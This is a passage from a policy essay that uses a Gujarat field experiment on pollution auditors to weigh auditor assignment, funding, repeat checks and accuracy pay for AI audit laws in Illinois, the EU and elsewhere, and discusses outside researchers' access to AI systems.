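4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also repeated readings at factories under the old system and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for fine particles in the air, while the researchers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the law without looking suspiciously low.

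Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average factory pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The improvement was mostly in water pollution and concentrated among the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings made the effect look larger, and when the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

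The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. So the new system reduced some of the worst pollution, but it didn't clearly bring more factories into compliance. The researchers think the dirtiest factories responded most because the board kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the board used those penalties to cut off water or electricity at least once at about 10% of the factories.

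The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show what any one of them would have achieved alone. A factory might bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat checks might do little if the factory could hire someone more lenient the next year. The pollution readings that auditors reported rose suddenly when accuracy pay began, which is weaker evidence that it helped by itself. But every auditor in the new system moved to accuracy pay at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise.

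Even with honest auditors, about 30% of factories filed no report in each year under the new system, much as before. Some said the requirement didn't apply to them, as many New York employers have.

### Using Gujarat's methods for AI audits

None of the main laws on AI or platform audits uses the full Gujarat design.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | None as routine |
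| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Common fund | 20% of readings |
| New York's Local Law 144 | Employer | Employer | None required |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | None required |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessments | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | If the Under Secretary orders them |

Illinois and the EU forbid fees that depend on the result, so a developer can't offer $1 million for a favourable report and $500,000 for a critical one. But an auditor can still worry about losing a $1 million client, even if the developer never mentions the possibility. Gujarat's three-year limit on working with one factory didn't remove this pressure either, because an auditor known to be lenient could find work at another factory.

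Random assignment would be difficult with so few AI auditors. A draw might give a developer a firm that advises its main competitor or knows nothing about biological weapons. A state could let the developer exclude firms with a real conflict of interest and then draw from the rest, but with only three or four firms, few might remain.

A simpler rule would let the developer choose its auditor for a three-year term and require official permission to end the appointment early. Under that rule, X could not have replaced FTI after one bad report without the Commission's agreement. The auditor would still want to be rehired when the term ended, so legislators might also bar an immediate second term. That would be practical only if enough other firms could take over.

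A common fund looks easier to set up. Illinois could collect the auditors' fees along with the administrative charges it already plans for large developers. Repeating a fifth of the work would add about $1.3 million to the middle estimate for a year's audits, bringing the total to roughly $1.15 million per developer. The state would have to adjust a flat fee for the developers' different sizes and set it high enough that it doesn't encourage auditors to skip work.

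With only seven audits, repeating part of each one would make more sense than fully repeating one or two. A second team could take a promise the first auditor had marked as kept, such as testing whether the release version helps with biological weapons, and check the logs or rerun the test. This is a more direct check than a PCAOB inspection, in which inspectors mainly review the auditor's own evidence.

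Paying auditors for accuracy works only where there is a right answer to compare their reports with. Two teams that measure the same factory chimney in the same way should get similar numbers, but two honest assessors could easily disagree on whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to guess what the other was going to say. The Gujarat results therefore support repeat checks for compliance audits and standardized evaluations, but they provide little evidence about adequacy assessments.

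Penalties may be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's pollution board could cut off a factory's electricity, while Illinois can only impose fines that are small for a large developer. More honest auditors would still help customers and legislators, but a developer might not fix the failures they accurately report.

### Auditors the company did not hire

Even an auditor chosen by the state examines only what the law assigns. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue for a larger role for people with no contract with the company, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups. They compare audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health care, and conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers accountable. Outsiders also need legal arrangements that let them examine systems and require someone to act on what they find.

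Uninvited outsiders have found serious faults in AI products. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They needed only access to products already on sale. The programs were wrong about no more than 0.8% of light-skinned men but up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests later that year, all three companies had released versions that made far fewer mistakes on dark-skinned women.

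A company can often withdraw even that access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements with the help of volunteers, saying they had broken its privacy rules. An AI developer can likewise close the account of a safety researcher who keeps trying to get dangerous answers from its model, because a criminal may type the same questions. Legislators could protect researchers who register in advance and report their findings to the developer, without giving the researchers any confidential material.

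Outsiders who test only public products can't find faults in a developer's internal models. But there are two serious objections to giving them access to internal systems. Someone could use that access to steal a model, and a stolen copy can't be recalled. A competitor could also fund friendly researchers to learn how the developer trains its models, which is a trade secret.

Under the DSA, a regulator rules on similar objections. Researchers who want a platform's internal data to study systemic risks apply to a national authority. They must be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data safe. The platform may object that access would create a significant security risk or expose trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative, and the authority decides. The Commission adopted the detailed rules only in 2025, so it is too early to say how well they work.

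A similar procedure could work for some of an AI developer's records, such as incident reports and the results of old safety tests, but it is much less suitable for the models themselves. Researchers might examine the models on the developer's premises, as Illinois auditors may have to do with documents, although the developer would then control the room and the equipment.

Outsiders can't replace a required audit, because they choose the subjects that interest them. A university researcher can build a career on finding a new way to defeat a model's safeguards, but probably not on checking 40 routine promises in a safety framework. Outsiders' findings could still improve the required audit. A statute could direct the auditor to collect complaints and published research about the developer, investigate the serious ones and explain in its report any disagreement with them. Under that rule,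 FTI would have had to collect complaints from the researchers X had turned away before it passed X on giving them access.
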